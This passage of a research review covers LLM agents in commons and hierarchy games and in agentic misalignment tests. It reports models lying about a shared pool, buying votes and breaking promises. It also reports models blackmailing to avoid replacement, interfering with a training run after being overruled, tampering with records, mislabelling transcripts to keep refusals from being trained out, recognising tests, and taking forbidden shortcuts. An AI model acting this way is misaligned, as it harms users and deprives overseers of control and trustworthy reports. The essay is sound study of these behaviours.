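*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) comes closer to the case of Leopold by giving the same model more or less power. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120. In each of 12 rounds they take money from it, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. Together they can therefore take $60 every round and the pool will refill, but if they take too much it collapses.

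Equal citizens choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. A boss has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A king also moves last and can take everything left. In the final version, the king can lie to the others about how much is in the pool. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per cell.

| Model | Equal citizens | Boss | King | King who can lie |
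|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same calculation gives about 20,900 for the variation between rules and 15,100 for the variation between models, so here the rules account for more of the variation. The pattern also fits the revelation claim well, because five of the six models looked identical as equal citizens, but their results as bosses ranged from complete success to complete failure.

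Greed does not adequately explain the failures. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind. A king who takes the whole $120 in the first round earns $40 and ends the game. If nobody took anything, he would earn $30 each round, or $360 in total. GPT-4o-mini agents with a king usually destroyed the pool within two rounds, which is a poor strategy even for a selfish ruler. Yet in a separate quiz, all six models nearly always correctly identified the sustainable strategy as more profitable.

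GPT-4o and o3 did better, but perhaps not because they were generous. In the successful runs that Borah describes in detail, their kings took little until the final round, then took a large share. A selfish ruler who knew when his reign would end would do much the same. Brazilian mayors who could not run again also stole more than those who could. The experiment would test restraint better if the kings did not know which round was the last.

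### A manager who can punish

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested six models in what they call the Hierarchical Game. Five agents receive 20 tokens each round and decide how many to put in a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and everyone gets an equal share. An agent that contributes *c* tokens, when the group contributes *C* in total, earns

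20 − c + 1.6C/5

A contributed token returns only 0.32 tokens to the agent that gave it, so a selfish agent contributes nothing. Each agent earns 20 tokens if no one contributes and 32 if everyone contributes fully.

In some versions one agent is a manager, who can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes three from a worker or gives a worker three. A worker saves 13.6 tokens by contributing nothing instead of everything, so a five-token punishment, which takes away 15, is enough to deter a worker from doing this. The manager can punish two workers that heavily in one round, but not four.

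In the most prominent result, Grok 3 contributed in 16 percent of its turns without a manager and in 100 percent with one. However, only the groups with managers could send messages in the original comparison. Seyedin and colleagues also tested messages separately and ran the condition with neither messages nor a manager twice. The table shows the percentage of turns in which agents contributed anything.

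| Model | Neither (first experiment) | Neither (second experiment) | Messages only | Messages and a manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 16 | 4.5 | 95 | 100 |
| Qwen Plus | 0 | 0 | 62 | 56 to 96.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 55.5 | 93 | at least 96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64 | 97 | 100 | at least 96 |

Messages alone account for most of the improvement in both Grok and Qwen. It is unclear how much a manager added, because Qwen's rate with a manager varied widely between experiments. The two experiments without messages or managers should have given similar results, but Gemini's rate differed by 40 points between them and DeepSeek's by 33. With at most five trials per condition, smaller differences elsewhere in the study could easily be due to chance.

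Qwen contributed more often under a manager than alone, but it kept breaking its promises. Between 13 and 33 percent of its promises did not match what it then gave, depending on the type of manager. It broke about a fifth of them whether punishments were public or anonymous. Rules can therefore change one kind of behavior while barely affecting a closely related one.

**Changing the manager.** In another experiment, Seyedin and colleagues put a manager running one model in charge of four workers running another. They conclude that the workers' model determines cooperation, because Claude and Grok workers always contributed something, whoever managed them. But Claude workers gave about 20 tokens under a Grok manager and only 10 under a Qwen manager, so the manager seems to have affected how much they gave, although each pairing had only two trials. None of these managers punished or rewarded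 anyone, so any influence must have come through messages, the managers' own contributions or the possibility of punishment.

**Paying the manager.** When the elected manager earned no salary, only Claude and Qwen privately offered favours in exchange for votes. When the manager earned five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made such offers too, and only GPT-4o made none. This fits selectorate theory. A salary makes winning more valuable, and one private deal may be enough to win, because a candidate can win with two of the five votes if the others scatter. Agents kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace, which also fits the theory, since nobody could enforce the promises. Some "deals" look fairly innocent, though. In one, Claude promised to reward agents who cooperated and asked for a vote.

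Groups made up of a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, while mixed groups replaced theirs in four of 48. Seyedin and colleagues blame challengers for splitting the opposition vote. Another explanation, in Fearon's terms, is that every candidate in a single-model group was a copy of the same model, so voters had no better type to choose.

The prompt also told every worker to maximise its own total earnings. Selectorate theory assumes a selfish ruler, and this instruction was meant to create one. GPT-4o contributed half its tokens anyway, while Qwen, left alone, contributed nothing. GPT-4o may have been more generous, or Qwen may have followed the instruction more literally.

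### Threats of replacement

A ruler who might lose power has a strong incentive to act badly, and in 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether language models respond to similar incentives. They put 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where a model might learn that the company planned to replace it or that its assigned goal conflicted with the company's. Fortune (2025) reported that models which normally refused harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when they had no ethical way to reach their goals.

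According to VentureBeat, leading models blackmailed someone in 65 to 96 percent of runs when they faced both threats. When the researchers removed both, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. The situation therefore strongly affected most of the models. But Anthropic had deliberately limited the models' choices, so these rates do not show how often a model would blackmail someone if it had other ways to object.

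Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, compared with up to 96 percent of runs for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic changed the models' training but not the incentives in the test. In experiments with an older model, training on examples of resisting temptation reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Adding ethical reasoning to those examples reduced it to 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised people facing dilemmas, worked equally well.

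The perfect score may partly reflect models that recognised the test. In a report quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised tests without saying so. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed signs of this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent. That is far below 96 percent, which suggests that training changed more than the model's ability to recognise a test, though the researchers may not have suppressed all of its awareness.

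Lynch and colleagues also tried new scenarios on 2026 models. In one, an AI research agent had to run a training procedure after its managers overruled its ethical objections. In another, a company founder asked an AI assistant to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended in misconduct.

| Model | Interfered with the training run | Tampered with company records |
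|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 |

Models in identical situations behaved very differently, but they can't be ranked on a single scale from good to bad. Grok 4.3 rarely defied its managers and nearly always helped the founder, so obedience could explain both results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did roughly the opposite. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models.

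Their work also raises doubts about AI judges. They asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When Claude Opus 4.8 learned that a truthful label would help train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 74 percent of the time. When the wrong label would have helped train them out, it gave that label only 3 percent of the time. The Gemini and GPT judges they tested did this much less, so the result does not discredit the judge in the simulated governments. Many of the judges' explanations concerned protecting people from surveillance or other AIs from harm, which shows that conduct can change with its consequences even when the motive is not selfish.

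### Ordinary tasks with a forbidden shortcut

A model that plays a king or a threatened employee may also be writing what such a character would do in a story. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) uses a design that could help separate the effects of role-play from those of incentives. Agents play the same game with or without an assigned character, and with the payoffs either visible or hidden. An agent that stays in character even when it loses points by doing so is following the role.

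Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models routine computer tasks instead of dramatic roles. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. For example, a model had to keep a cloud service running on a budget that was too small. It could request more money, or take credits from another team without approval. Software checked what the model had done, so the main results did not depend on an AI judge. The models clearly mentioned that the task might be a test in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts.

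The models took the shortcut in 5.1 percent of runs. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 1.9 to 17.6 percent, but telling models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it more often if it helped with the task than if it was useless. These results support the incentive claim, although the incentive was to finish the task rather than to gain power.

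The choice of model mattered almost as much as blocking the official procedure. Two Gemini models took the shortcut in 17 percent of runs, compared with 2.2 percent for the other eight models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the official procedure was blocked in the cloud budget task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits.

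Managing a cloud budget is very different from controlling a national treasury, but small changes in the rules had large effects even on the worst offenders, the two Gemini models. In a follow-up where the procedure was blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to four, and so did giving them an official way to report that they were stuck.
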